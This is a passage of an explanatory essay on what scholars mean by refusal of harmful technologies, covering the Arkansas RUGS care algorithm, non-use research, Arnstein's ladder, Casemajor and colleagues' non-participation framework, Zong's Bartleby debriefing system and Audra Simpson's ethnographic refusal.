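# Refusal of Harmful Technologies: What Scholars Mean by It and Whether It Shifts Power

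## What refusal means in the study of technology

In the study of technology, refusal means deliberately saying no to a technology or to the authority of those who run it. People refuse alone or in groups, and they may refuse a phone app, a camera at work, a company's collection of data, or software that decides who gets a public benefit. Scholars who use the term treat refusal as a political choice with reasons and aims, but they disagree about how much it achieves.

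One such refusal came from Arkansas, where the state had brought in an algorithm called RUGS to allot hours of home care to people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. The new allotments cut many disabled people's care severely. One of them wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off and go back to assessment by human beings, a request that a better formula would not have met. Nobody in the state could explain why this person's hours had fallen. Officials fought the campaign against the algorithm, and ending its use took three years and a state court ruling. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, credit the outcome to the affected people, their legal advocates and the press together.

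### Refusal and the words around it

Most of the scholarship comes from two fields. Science and technology studies examines how people and institutions make knowledge and machines, and how these in turn organize social life. Critical algorithm studies asks similar questions about software that ranks, recommends or decides. Both fields treat a system as people, rules and software together. The Arkansas case shows why, since the cuts to people's care required a program that allotted hours, a state agency that acted on the allotment, and officials who defended a result they could not explain. Johnson and colleagues describe algorithms as "assemblages" of social relationships that keep a technology going. They include hand-written rules as well as machine learning, and the term "automated system" covers both.

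Refusal differs from non-use, which is the absence of use for any reason. The person who wrote to the state of Arkansas had no use of RUGS to give up, because it was officials who used it, on that person's case. Some Amazon drivers put stickers over the AI cameras that the company had introduced to watch them, and kept driving. Even when people can choose whether to use a technology, their choice may not match their opinion of it. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 15 queer artists in the United States about generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. Eight of them never used it, including one who felt neutral about it. Another artist strongly disliked it but still used it on rare occasions. The 15 artists answered a call on Reddit and Twitter and don't represent artists in general,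 but their answers are enough to show that counting non-users does not measure refusal.

An opt-out is a way to decline that the operator or the law provides, usually to one person at a time. People can refuse a technology by opting out, but someone else sets the terms, and the system keeps running for everyone who stays. Sweidan and Ejercito (2022), in *Non-user*, point out that a person who leaves one company's platform may just join a competitor's. They distinguish these private exits from organised boycotts, which connect individual decisions through shared political and ethical commitments. Many systems offer no workable opt-out, which is one reason Johnson and colleagues study the decisions of organisations rather than those of individual users.

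Resistance is harder to distinguish from refusal, and scholars disagree on how to do so. It usually means pushing back against a stronger party, often from inside the system and on its terms, as when a claimant appeals against a score. Some scholars, including the anthropologist Carole McGranahan, contrast this with refusal, which rejects the stronger party's standing to set the terms. Others do not separate the two. Milan (2024), in *Resistance in the data-driven society*, lists six tactics of resistance (self-defence, subversion, avoidance, literacy, counter-imagination and advocacy campaigning), and much of what other scholars call refusal would fall under avoidance. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025), a taxonomy of challenges to the idea that AI is inevitable, gives resisting and refusing separate headings.

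The distinction matters because, according to *Resistance and refusal to algorithmic harms*, the dominant mode of resistance "filters up" to the large technology companies, which translate it into design fixes. A campaign against biased software then ends with the same company in charge of less biased software. In *From access and transparency to refusal*, James, Hynes and colleagues (2023) treat refusal as a response to government by algorithm that is separate from demands for access and transparency, and they link it to radically different social and economic arrangements. That is a large claim, since many refusals have narrower aims, like that of the person in Arkansas who wanted the old assessment back.

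Repair and abandonment are both actions by organisations. Repair means fixing a harmful system while keeping it in use, for instance by correcting a formula or letting social workers override its scores. Abandonment means deciding to stop designing, developing or using a system because of its actual or possible harms. Johnson and colleagues call an organisation with the power to make that decision an "algorithm owner". They also distinguish action "from above", by those who build, buy, run or regulate a system, from action "from below", by people without direct control over it. In these terms, the Arkansas letter was a refusal from below and the end of RUGS was an abandonment from above. Refusal from below does not guarantee abandonment from above, and some systems stay in use for years despite protests.

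In AI engineering, "refusal" means that a language model declines a user's request, which is different from people refusing a technology. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracks how models refuse requests over time.

### From laggards to non-users

Earlier research on how technologies spread left little room for refusal. The best-known theory, Everett Rogers's diffusion of innovations, sorts people by when they adopt a new technology. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly among "innovators" and "early adopters", speeding up through the "early majority" and "late majority", and slowing again once only the "laggards" remain. This scheme treats people who refuse a technology as people who have not adopted it yet. As Satchell and Dourish point out in *Beyond The User* (2009), if non-use is temporary and nearly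 everyone eventually adopts, then non-users are statistically irrelevant, and the task for designers of computer systems is to turn them into users.

The literature on the "digital divide" took a more sympathetic view of non-users, as people shut out by poverty, geography or lack of skill. *How (can) non users engage with technology* prefers the term "digital exclusion", because "divide" sounds even-handed and makes the gap look like a product of the technology. The harm this research describes is real, but its remedy is access, which does not help people who already have access and do not want it.

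The sociologist Sally Wyatt argued that both approaches missed a group of people. In *They came, they surfed, they went back to the beach* (2000), a 1999 conference paper that later circulated on a mailing list, Wyatt reported searching the literature for people who had given up the internet and finding almost nothing. The exception was two American telephone surveys by James Katz and Philip Aspden, who had included "former user" as a category only for logical completeness. In October 1995 they were surprised to find that former and current users each made up about 8 per cent of the sample. By November 1996 both groups had grown, current users to 19 per cent and former users to 11 per cent.

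Wyatt sorted non-users by whether they had ever used the internet and whether their present non-use was voluntary. That gives four groups, which later work calls resisters (who never wanted it), rejecters (who tried it and left by choice), the excluded (who never had access) and the expelled (who lost it). Cheaper connections may help the excluded and the expelled, but they are irrelevant to the other two groups. A policy that does not distinguish between the four groups treats a choice as, in Wyatt's words, "a deficiency to be remedied". *Non-Users Also Matter* (Wyatt 2003) brought the argument into a widely read collection on technology and its users.

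Wyatt gave the personal example of never having owned a car, despite holding a driving licence and being able to afford one. Wyatt noted that people usually see the lack of a car as a sign of deprivation, and that even scholars of technology found it bizarre to go without one by choice. One close friend attributed the choice to a failure to grow up. Cars still affected Wyatt's life by polluting the air, slowing the buses and making it necessary to watch out for traffic when cycling. This limits what one person can achieve by refusing a technology that others have adopted, since that person still lives with its effects.

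Later research divided non-use further. Satchell and Dourish proposed six forms: lagging adoption, active resistance, disenchantment, disenfranchisement, displacement (where someone else operates the technology on a person's behalf) and disinterest. Active resistance is the closest to refusal, since they describe it as a positive effort, while the others may involve no effort. In *Why study technology non-use?*, Baumer, Ames and colleagues added the "lagging resister", who wants to stop using a technology but does not. They also drew attention to power by asking how governments, companies and other organisations widen or narrow people's choices about use.

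Surveys on generative AI show why the older categories have survived alongside the newer ones. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,906 Italian-speaking adults, of whom 373 had not used an AI chatbot in the previous twelve months. About 40 per cent of these non-users cited a lack of competence as a key obstacle, so exclusion explains a good part of the non-use, but not all of it. Respondents volunteered, mostly through online channels, so the survey probably missed many of the people least at ease with computers, and the true share of excluded people may well be higher.

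Not everyone who doesn't use a technology is refusing it, since some people are merely uninterested. The clearest signs of refusal are the reasons people give. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) categorized the ethical reasons that scientists who write code gave for not adopting generative AI tools. Concern for the environment came up 25 times, objections to the companies and their practices 24, general mistrust 13, worse code and professional ethics 5 each, and the loss of programming skill 2. A training course would answer few of these objections, because most of them concern how other people make and run the tools.

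### Arnstein's ladder

Researchers studying citizen participation took up the question of power much earlier and from a different starting point. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, drew on experience as an adviser to Model Cities, an American federal programme for poor urban districts. Arnstein complained that officials praised "participation" while keeping every decision for themselves. The article defines citizen participation as citizen power, meaning a redistribution that lets people without power help set goals, allocate money and run programmes. It then ranks eight kinds of participation as rungs of a ladder, by how much citizens determine the result.

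| Level | Rungs, from the top down | What citizens can do |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen power | Citizen control; delegated power; partnership | Run a programme, hold most of the seats, or bargain with officials |
| Tokenism | Placation; consultation; informing | Advise, speak or listen, while officials keep the right to decide |
| Nonparticipation | Therapy; manipulation | Lend their names, or submit to being "cured" |

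"Nonparticipation," at the bottom of Arnstein's ladder, is close to the opposite of refusal, because powerholders do it to people in the name of participation. In manipulation, members of an advisory committee lend their names to a plan while officials instruct them in its merits. As an example of therapy, Arnstein describes a father in Pennsylvania whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them both home. When the father complained to the board of the local anti-poverty agency, the board invited him to sessions on child care and did not investigate the hospital.

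Arnstein's ladder has no rung for people who recognise sham participation and stay away. Each higher rung represents deeper involvement, so the ladder does not distinguish a resident who boycotts a sham committee from one who never heard of it. Arnstein mentions in passing that residents of some neighbourhoods were so tired of attitude surveys that they had begun to demand a fee for interviews, but the typology has no category for them. Arnstein concedes other gaps. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, real programmes might need 150 rungs, and the ladder leaves out obstacles to climbing it, such as racism and distrust.

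Arnstein's ladder does offer a test for studying refusal. Arnstein asks who makes the final decision in any arrangement, and researchers can ask the same question about an automated system after people have refused it.

### Power-over, power-to and power shifts

Political theorists distinguish power-over, the ability to get others to act or to put up with something, from power-to, the ability to act oneself. The upper rungs of Arnstein's ladder are largely about power-over, since they concern seats, votes and control of a budget. Refusal usually starts from power-to. An artist who takes drawings off the web so that nobody can train a model on them doesn't need anyone's consent, but doing so may not give the artist any power over the company that builds the model.

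The people in Arkansas were in a weaker position than the artist. They needed the care, so they could hardly boycott the programme that supplied it. They also lacked power over the state until a court eventually gave it to them.

As a working definition, a power shift is a lasting change in who decides whether and how an organisation uses a system, or in who bears the system's burdens. One can change without the other. If care hours in Arkansas recovered for good once RUGS was gone, the people who had lost care would be relieved of that burden, but the return of human assessors would not by itself give them any say over the state's next method. Johnson and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from earlier scholarship, are suitably cautious in writing that abandonment can "open up possibilities for power shifts".

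### A scattered literature

Existing research offers no single verdict on refusal because the studies are about different things. In *(Re)assembling algorithmic resistance*, Zenkl (2026) reviewed 106 publications on resistance to algorithms and sorted them into seven clusters, including "Algorithm Aversion", "Mundane Opposition" and "Epistemic and Ontological Refusal". Zenkl compares the clusters on six properties of the resistance they study: intentionality, scale, visibility, material form, course over time and the relations involved. Zenkl describes the research in these clusters as disconnected and argues that each cluster's theories and methods help produce the kind of resistance its researchers report.

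Even readers who don't accept all of that argument can see the practical difficulty. Psychologists call people's reluctance to rely on a computer's judgement "algorithm aversion", and researchers typically measure it in experiments on individuals. Even a sound experiment of this kind may be no guide to whether a tenants' group can get a camera system out of its building. Anyone citing evidence about refusal therefore has to state who refused, what they refused and what they were trying to change.

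Scholars take four main positions on what refusal is for. Nathalie Casemajor and colleagues understand it as political action, and classify both participation and non-participation as active or passive. Indigenous, Black and feminist scholars describe refusal as setting one's own terms. A third view, usually traced to the Luddites, treats it as a way for users, workers and makers to exert collective pressure. A fourth group criticises all three, arguing that repair and participation do more good than walking away. These positions disagree largely over four questions of fact: what a person loses by refusing, how many people must refuse before a system is affected, when an organisation withdraws a system, and whether withdrawal shifts power or only moves the system somewhere else.

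## Refusal as political action: the non-participation framework

In *Non-participation in digital media*, Casemajor, Couture and colleagues (2015) work out what it would mean to treat the refusal of digital media as political action. They write mainly about platforms such as Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which depend on what their users post. They claim that people can sometimes achieve more by declining to take part in a flawed system than by joining it, provided the system does not respond to attempts to change it from inside.

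### What earlier models left out

Casemajor and colleagues begin with two objections to earlier scholarship on participation, namely Arnstein's ladder and the work of Nico Carpentier, who brought similar ideas to the study of media. For Carpentier, participation is political when the people who make a decision together have roughly equal power over it.

Their first objection is that these models use a single scale, from less participation to more. People who desert a platform, block it or slow it down for a political purpose have no place on that scale. Carpentier mentions a right not to participate but does not build it into the model. The scale also implies a value judgement, because it presents participation as the only way to gain power and everything else as powerlessness.

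This disagreement is partly about definitions. Arnstein defined participation as power, so residents who won control of a programme by boycotting its advisory committee would rank high on her ladder. Casemajor and colleagues accept that some of what they call non-participation might count as principled participation in the older models.

The second, more serious objection is that earlier scholars mostly assumed the setting in which citizens participate was itself unproblematic. On a commercial platform, taking part also means handing over data, and the company excludes users from important decisions, so participating more can leave a person with less power. Someone who posts on Facebook every day participates a great deal by any ordinary measure, yet has no say in what the company does with the posts.

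### Four categories

Casemajor and colleagues therefore distinguish participation in a given platform from non-participation, and active from passive forms of each. People are active in this sense if they have reflected on what they are able to do and act to further a political end. They are passive if they take part or stay away without such an end. Many passive participants know that a company records what they do and carry on regardless.

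| Category | What it means | Examples from Casemajor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Active participation | Taking part in a platform to reach an explicit political goal | Deliberating through LiquidFeedback, software for collective decisions; building free software; opening a chat channel to discuss political action |
| Passive participation | Taking part while others make the decisions | "Liking" a Facebook post; searching the web or sending email under surveillance |
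| Active non-participation | Evading, disrupting or leaving a platform for a political reason | Hiding one's identity with Tor, an anonymity network; flooding a website with traffic until it fails; leaving Twitter over privacy |
| Passive non-participation | Staying outside for incidental or imposed reasons | Lack of interest; no internet connection; a preference for Windows that rules out an Apple service; state censorship |

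These categories differ from Wyatt's four groups of non-users because Wyatt asked whether people stayed away voluntarily, while Casemajor and colleagues ask whether they did so for a political reason. Somebody who tried the internet, found it dull and gave it up is a voluntary non-user in Wyatt's scheme and a passive non-participant in theirs. Passive non-participation is therefore a very broad category, which includes both a bored teenager and a dissident whose government has blocked a website.

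The labels describe a person's relation to one system, so the same act can fall under two of them. Someone who uses Google with an ad blocker to avoid surveillance is an active non-participant in Google's tracking and an active participant among the blocker's users. Members of Anonymous, a loose network of activist hackers, likewise organised in chat channels to knock other people's websites offline. People also move between categories over time. A campaign to bring the internet to a poor region may aim to turn passive non-participants into active participants, but if the new users mostly supply data to advertisers, it has made them passive participants.

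Casemajor and colleagues also do not think everyone should be active all the time. A group that decides things together needs members who will go along with decisions they did not push for.

### Surveillance, capture and recuperation

What makes participation passive, in their account, is a set of three overlapping practices by companies and governments.

Surveillance is the collection and sorting of data about people to control them or influence their behaviour. A central body organises it, and it usually does not interrupt what people are doing. Examples include cameras in city streets and, more recently, the mass collection of emails and browsing records.

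Philip Agre contrasted capture with surveillance in a 1994 article. In capture, an organisation tracks people and objects to run its operations more efficiently, and reorganises their activity so that it can be tracked. For example, a supermarket that wants to know what each customer buys has to get customers to present a loyalty card at the till. Google's use of search records to improve its results and place advertisements is also an example of capture.

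In recuperation, an organisation redirects what people do towards goals other than their own. Companies hold hackathons, unpaid programming contests that borrow hackers' working style to improve corporate products, and social networks make money from posts without paying the people who wrote them. Casemajor and colleagues also include official "civic engagement" websites where visitors cannot affect any decision, which would count as tokenism in Arnstein's terms.

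Even people who participate actively are subject to these practices. A programmer may contribute to a free software project and have a real say in its development while an outside company's cookie records the visit.

### Obfuscation, sabotage and exodus

Casemajor and colleagues also divide active non-participation into three forms. One is obfuscation, a term from Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, which means feeding a system misleading, false or ambiguous information so that its data lose value. One person can do it by giving Facebook a false name and age. Groups can do more, as when some shoppers swap supermarket loyalty cards with strangers, which preserves their discounts but muddles the supermarket's records. Tor works only as a collective effort. It hides the origin of each message by passing it through many other computers, and hides it better as more people join.

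Sabotage means hindering a platform or turning it against its owner's purpose. People can hinder a site by flooding it with traffic, or by swarming into a forum until nobody can hold a conversation there. As an example of turning a platform against its owner's purpose, Casemajor and colleagues describe a 2012 case in Italy, where Ikea faced strikes and pickets at its Piacenza warehouse after several outsourced workers were fired. As part of a branding campaign, the company had just launched a website where customers could discuss its products and the theme of "change". Visitors filled it with proposals such as "stop firing workers" and "boycott Ikea", and the company shut the site down after a few days.

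The protesters clearly spoiled a piece of marketing. It's hard to tell how much else they achieved, because Casemajor and colleagues do not report whether the workers got their jobs back. The label "non-participation" fits only because the protesters rejected the purpose for which Ikea had invited them, and it is still a little odd for a protest that consisted of writing lots of posts on the company's website.

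Exodus is principled withdrawal, such as giving up Gmail and every other Google service to avoid surveillance. It includes declining to adopt a technology, as with hackers who refuse new generations of mobile phones because they think the design takes control away from the user. Some, but not all, people leave to build an alternative, such as the social network Diaspora or a neighbourhood's own wireless network.

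Casemajor and colleagues connect exodus with the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which described two responses to an organisation in decline. Its customers or members can leave (exit), or they can stay and press for improvement (voice). Exit puts pressure on the organisation from outside. Hirschman preferred voice, as Casemajor and colleagues acknowledge, and by his definitions the Ikea protest looks more like voice than exit, although the protesters offered little constructive advice. Exit is also harder for some people than for others. Some jobs require a Facebook account, and many people, women especially, rely on the site for the work of keeping a family in touch.

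### A writer whose posts train a language model

The framework predates current language models but applies easily to them. Suppose an AI company uses a crawler, a program that automatically copies web pages, to collect a writer's public blog and forum posts, then trains a model on them. The writer is then a passive participant in making that model.

For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers about their part in AI. One developer described building AI tools as "active" participation, and leaving code online where companies could train on it as "passive". Another interviewee had realised that research blogs written for human readers were now training data. Ajmani and colleagues also describe the "reluctant data contributor", who would withdraw from training if someone explained what was happening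 and offered the choice. Their example is a volunteer forum moderator who knew that companies trained models on the forum and saw no options except leaving the community or accepting it. The interviewees knew far more about AI than most people do, so the study can't show how common such reluctance is.

The moderator's position shows a flaw in the framework. Casemajor and colleagues define "passive" by the absence of political intention, but they describe passive participation mainly as a lack of control. The moderator had a definite view about training but could act on it only by leaving. The category therefore includes both people who have never thought about the matter and people who object strongly but lack control.

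Under Casemajor and colleagues' definition, the writer would need a political aim to become an active participant, so taking paid work in AI would not be enough. One of the interviewees, a clinician, had willingly joined a company to label mental-health data and was glad to be helping therapists. Ajmani and colleagues count this as active participation because the clinician did it knowingly and on purpose, but for Casemajor and colleagues it would also have to serve a political end. A writer who donated essays to a publicly governed model so that speakers of a minority language had some say over how it handled their language would meet both definitions.

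The writer has the most options in active non-participation. Deleting the blog or moving it behind a paywall would be a form of exodus. Filling it with misleading text to spoil the training data would be obfuscation. A milder option is to ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a file that websites have long used to list what crawlers may and may not copy. In October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a new signal in that file that lets a site decline all AI training in a few lines. Cooper (2026) points out in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the proposal is not an official internet standard, though the four companies may make it one in practice if they all adopt it by 2027 as promised.

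The opt-out signal is only a request. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, stresses that publishers will still depend on the companies to honour it. A workshop report from the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) similarly distinguishes between declaring a preference and using something like a paywall to keep crawlers out. The opt-out settings on Substack, LinkedIn and Meta's platforms also do not apply retroactively, according to Folgner (2026), in *Can you stop AI companies from training on what you write?*. A writer who uses them this year therefore remains a passive participant in every model that companies have already trained on the older posts.

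The writer might also stay out of a model without deciding to. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by a technical standards body for the news industry, found that 41.3 per cent of the sites it checked had instructions barring the crawler of Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, from the entire site. If a magazine does this without consulting its contributors, and the crawler obeys, the contributors become passive non-participants for those articles, while the magazine's editors may be active non-participants.

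Signing a petition is an obvious response that fits none of the four categories well. The Writers' Guild of Great Britain's *Writers and AI* asks people to sign a petition to require AI companies to disclose their training data. Writers who sign are participating actively in politics, and in Hirschman's terms they are using voice, but signing does not change their place in the training data.

### Intention and result

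A writer who adds the new signal to a blog counts as an active non-participant whether or not any crawler obeys it. Casemajor and colleagues deliberately define "active" and "passive" by what people intend rather than by what happens. They note that an active non-participant may produce quite unintended results, and they cite earlier research on television audiences that found being active is not the same as being powerful.

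The choice lets them recognise failed acts as political, but it also means that the category can't be used as evidence of an effect. To find out whether a boycott classed as "active non-participation" changed anything, somebody has to look at what the platform's owners did afterwards.

Casemajor and colleagues sometimes write as though they had shown more than this. In their introduction they describe non-participation as an action that "opens up possibilities for power shifts", and in their conclusion they say it can be empowering. Later in the conclusion they are more careful, hoping that further research will help to establish whether subtraction, disruption and exodus empower people. Their evidence supports the cautious version. Their examples illustrate categories, and the Ikea story, one of the few with an outcome, ends with a company taking down its own website.

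In 2024, Johnson and colleagues borrowed the phrase about power shifts to explain why it helps to see campaigns against an algorithm as refusal. They themselves, however, studied 40 cases of abandonment.

This changes who has to act. In the 2015 article, people were supposed to gain power by leaving, evading or disrupting a platform, which they can do without its owner's agreement, for example by quitting Facebook. In the 2024 article, the possible power shift comes when an organisation gives up a system, usually because people outside have demanded it. That can help far more people at once, including those who could never have left, but it leaves the final decision to the organisation. The 2015 article offers no evidence that this kind of withdrawal shifts power, because its argument was about what people do themselves. In both articles, the phrase expresses a hope that still needs testing.

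### Reading intentions from websites

Defining non-participation by intention also makes it hard to study, since intentions are difficult to see. Andersson (2016), in *No Digital "Castles in the Air"*, applied the framework to part of the Swedish radical left. The material came from a study of propaganda for political violence commissioned by the Swedish government, so it covered only a small militant fringe. Andersson looked at the websites of three groups, one devoted to animal liberation and two to militant anti-fascism.

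Only one of the three sites was still active. Anti-Fascist Action's website had gone offline around 2010, and the animal liberation site had not been updated since that year. The third group, Revolutionary Front, had published 19 YouTube videos and turned off comments on all of them. When it launched a Facebook page in late 2012, it announced the page as a way to spread its news and message and did not mention conversation. Its Twitter account was closed to outsiders.

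Andersson interprets the missing and neglected websites as exodus and the disabled comments as "semi-withdrawal", and finds no obfuscation or sabotage. On this reading, the groups were claiming autonomy, in keeping with their old motto about acting without being seen. They also had practical reasons for wanting control, since YouTube sometimes recommended extreme-right videos alongside Revolutionary Front's own.

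The interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. YouTube switches comments on by default, so someone in Revolutionary Front must have chosen to switch them off. A defunct website is much weaker evidence, since a group may lose one because a bill went unpaid or the volunteer who ran it moved away. Andersson quotes a commenter on a left-wing forum who praised Anti-Fascist Action for not wasting time on digital "castles in the air", but admits that nobody knows how well informed this person was. Andersson also says that an analysis of online content cannot establish intentions, which is a large gap for a framework that depends on them, and recommends interviews.

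Kaun and Treré (2018), in *Repression, resistance and lifestyle*, try to sort such cases by features that are easier to observe. They derive three types based on whether the disconnection comes from above or below, whether it is individual or collective, and whether it happens fast or slowly.

Authorities can impose disconnection as a form of repression, as the Egyptian government did when it cut off the internet on 28 January 2011 during mass protests. The shutdown backfired, in part because people who could no longer follow events online went to Tahrir Square to find out for themselves and meet others. Casemajor and colleagues would class the Egyptians who lost their connections as passive non-participants, a label that leaves out both the government's action and the people's response.

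Disconnection as resistance comes from below, and Kaun and Treré cite the Swedish groups as a slow, collective example. Disconnection as lifestyle covers people who delete a Facebook account or attend a digital detox camp, mostly as individuals and partly to show others what kind of person they are. The distinction is useful because the 2015 framework would treat both kinds of disconnection as active non-participation. A person who leaves Facebook with a public announcement about privacy is unlikely to have the same effect on the company as a group that strategically stays off it for years.

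### The Bartleby paradox

Casemajor and colleagues open and close their article with Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* (1853). Bartleby copies documents for a Wall Street lawyer, and one day answers a request with "I would prefer not to". He then declines one task after another until he does no work at all, and his employer cannot find any way to discipline him. Eventually he stops eating too, and starves to death.

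Bartleby is extremely free in that nobody can make him do anything, but this freedom gains him nothing. Casemajor and colleagues see the same paradox in a complete exit from digital media. People who leave may escape surveillance and capture, but they give up the chance to influence the technology's development from inside. Hirschman had noticed a related danger, that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and their departure ends the complaints that might have brought an improvement.

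Casemajor and colleagues leave the paradox open, asking whether Bartleby's death is a warning about non-participation or a sign of its radical potential. Their own condition partly answers the question, because people who leave a system that does not respond to pressure from inside give up little influence. The paradox is most troubling when a system responds a little, since staying might achieve something and it is hard to know how much. It is less troubling for people who, unlike Bartleby, leave together to build an alternative, because they can use their influence there.

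The media scholars Natale and Treré took a firmer line in 2020, arguing that large technology companies can easily adopt disconnection aimed at health and well-being and make it part of their business. This is recuperation again, with the companies absorbing refusal itself. Natale and Treré proposed "disconnection-through-engagement" instead, pointing to hacktivists and to critics such as Joseph Weizenbaum and Jaron Lanier, computer scientists who criticised technology they knew from the inside.

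Their argument works well against detox weekends and apps that limit screen time. It is less damaging to Casemajor and colleagues, who would not call a weekend offline active non-participation unless the person had a political purpose. But it still suggests that understanding a system well helps people refuse it better. The examples of Tor and card swapping support this, because both depend on people who know how the data collection works.

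### A system named after Bartleby

The computer scientist Jonathan Zong borrowed Melville's Bartleby for software that gives people a way to refuse to take part in online research. His MIT doctoral thesis, *Designing for Participation and Power in Data Collection and Analysis* (2024), addresses researchers' common practice of studying people's behaviour online without telling them. One such study, which had altered what hundreds of thousands of Facebook users saw in their news feeds, caused public outrage in 2014. Asking everyone beforehand is not always possible. Researchers who want to observe a discussion on Twitter cannot know in advance who will join it, and people may behave differently once they know they are being watched.

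The Bartleby system handles this by telling people afterwards, which researchers call debriefing. It sends each person a link to a page about the study, where they log in with their Twitter or Reddit account so the software can check that they were included. They then see why the researchers did the study and a table of the data collected about them. They can tick a box to withdraw, and can change their minds until a stated date. The page also gives contact details for the university's ethics board and invites comments. When people opted out of the studies in the thesis, Zong overwrote their entries in the research data.

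Zong tried the system on two studies run by collaborators. The first had collected more than five million public posts from 9,818 Twitter accounts whose owners had received copyright notices, to see whether people posted less after legal action. The second was an experiment in which researchers privately messaged only some first-time commenters in a feminist discussion community on Reddit.

| Study | Accounts selected for debriefing | Accounts messaged | Logged in | Opted out |
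|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 4,766 | 3,631 | 3 | 1 |
| Reddit | 1,342 | 1,177 | 10 | 3 |

Of the users who were sent a message, fewer than one in a thousand on Twitter and fewer than one in a hundred on Reddit logged in. Zong does not regard this as a failure, because the studies carried little risk, so most people may have been content to stay in them, and a real chance to leave protects people's autonomy even if nobody takes it. This moral argument is reasonable, but it depends on people having seen the message. Twitter had a filter that hid notifications it classified as automated, and Zong could not find out how many of the messages it hid, so the data cannot distinguish people who read the message and did nothing from people who never received it.

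Zong calls the people who did not respond "passive non-participants", a term from the 2015 framework. They did not take part in the debriefing, but their data stayed in the research, so they were passive participants in the study itself, which seems more important. The same applies to anyone who does not respond when a system includes people by default.

The thesis also replaces the framework's distinction between active and passive participation, which Casemajor and colleagues had based on intention. Zong distinguishes empowered from disempowered participation, and describes the aim of the work as moving people from disempowered participation to empowered non-participation. This definition includes the outcome, which Casemajor and colleagues had been careful to avoid, so it calls for evidence that people gained power. The four people who opted out gained control over their own records, but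 not over the choice of research question or the decision to include people without asking them.

On Reddit, 22 people wrote back to the system, more than logged in to it. Some of their 23 replies thanked the researchers and others swore at them. Several came from people the community's moderators had banned, who complained about how the moderators had treated them. The moderators had helped design the study and approved it on the community's behalf. Zong recognised these complaints as objections to the moderators' power more than to the research. Ticking the opt-out box would have removed these people from the data, but it could not have lifted their bans or given them any say over the moderators.

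## Refusal as setting one's own terms: Indigenous, Black and feminist scholarship

Indigenous, Black and feminist scholars argue that people who refuse deny that the other party had the authority to ask, and so make room for arrangements of their own. This account builds on the observation that a person who appeals against a decision usually accepts that somebody had the right to make it. Ticking an opt-out box is similar, because the box makes sense only if the company may collect data from everyone who leaves it empty.

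The case for refusal is strongest where accepting an authority is itself the injury. Suppose a state has taken a people's land and then invites them to apply for rights as its citizens. Successful applicants get the rights, but they also concede that the state was entitled to grant them, which they could have kept disputing by not applying. Casemajor and colleagues saw most reason to leave a system when it does not respond to pressure from inside. But if the objection is to the authority itself, a responsive system can also be worth refusing, because it had no right to make even a generous decision.

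### Simpson at Kahnawà:ke

The anthropologist Audra Simpson developed the idea from research in her own community, the Mohawks of Kahnawà:ke, a reserve in what is now southern Quebec. Earlier anthropologists had written a great deal about the Iroquois, the confederacy that includes the Mohawks, but mostly about ritual and timeless tradition. The people Simpson knew cared about tradition too, but they talked about nationhood, rights and who counted as one of them. *On Ethnographic Refusal* (Simpson, 2007) describes a community that had refused the authority of the Canadian state "at almost every turn".

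Membership was a painful subject. Under Canada's Indian Act, an Indian woman who married a white man lost her legal status as an Indian, and so did her children, while a white woman who married an Indian man gained it. Women fought this rule for a decade, lost in the Canadian courts and took their case to the United Nations. Canada then amended the Act through Bill C-31, which restored the women to the federal register but let each reserve decide whom to admit as a local member. Kahnawà:ke's elected government had drawn up a membership code that required 50 per cent Indian "blood".

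Simpson interviewed a man whose mother had lost her status by marrying a Canadian. He called himself a citizen of Kahnawà:ke, where he had lived all his life, but he was not on the membership list. When Simpson asked about the list and about Bill C-31, he kept answering that no one seemed to know. Simpson knew his situation, as did everyone else in the community, and took the answer to mean "let's just not say". Simpson stopped pressing him, and the article also omits the details.

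The interview contains two refusals. The man declined to explain himself, and Simpson declined to write down what both of them knew. She set a much stricter limit on disclosure than the professional codes of research ethics did, asking who would benefit from a disclosure and whether she could make it and still go home. An outsider reading the transcript might take the man at his word, since he also said that he had asked people and got no answers. Simpson's interpretation depends on inside knowledge that she deliberately leaves out of the article, so readers have to take her interpretation on trust.

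Simpson expects some readers to object that letting the people under study control what others may learn breaches shared standards of truth. Simpson replies that openness had never been neutral, because accounts of Indigenous people had helped others to dispossess them. Captain Cook, for example, reported that the Indigenous people of Australia had no form of land tenure, and the legal doctrine that the land had belonged to nobody stood until the country's High Court overturned it in 1992. Tuck and Yang's *R-Words* (2014) extended the argument to research methods generally. They reply to critics that they are not simply imposing limits on research, because research already has limits of its own that nobody notices.

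In *Consent's Revenge*, Simpson later explained that "resistance" was the wrong word for what people in Kahnawà:ke were doing, because theories of resistance interpret everything a state's opponents do in terms of its domination and so exaggerate how much the state matters. Many Mohawks declined to vote or pay taxes as Canadians, and told border guards that white people had put the border there, which meant longer waits at the crossing. By "revenge" Simpson means keeping an old injustice in view when everyone else regards it as settled, not harming whoever committed it.

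But refusing Canada's definition of an Indian did not settle who should write the next one. When the women who had married out asked to return, elected reserve councils defended the Indian Act against them. Some in Kahnawà:ke then saw Bill C-31 as Canada telling them, once again, who was an Indian. Their membership code defied Canadian norms, and those it harmed included the man in the interview, who thought it unfair that he could not run for the council. Simpson reports that residents argued about the code constantly, and that a rule based on lineage, applied by a board of elders, later replaced it. A community can have excellent reasons to reject an outside authority and still treat some of its own people badly. Simpson chooses not to tell the internal story of this struggle, which protects the community from hostile readers but makes it harder to judge how far the refusal represented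 everyone in the community.

### A relation between equals

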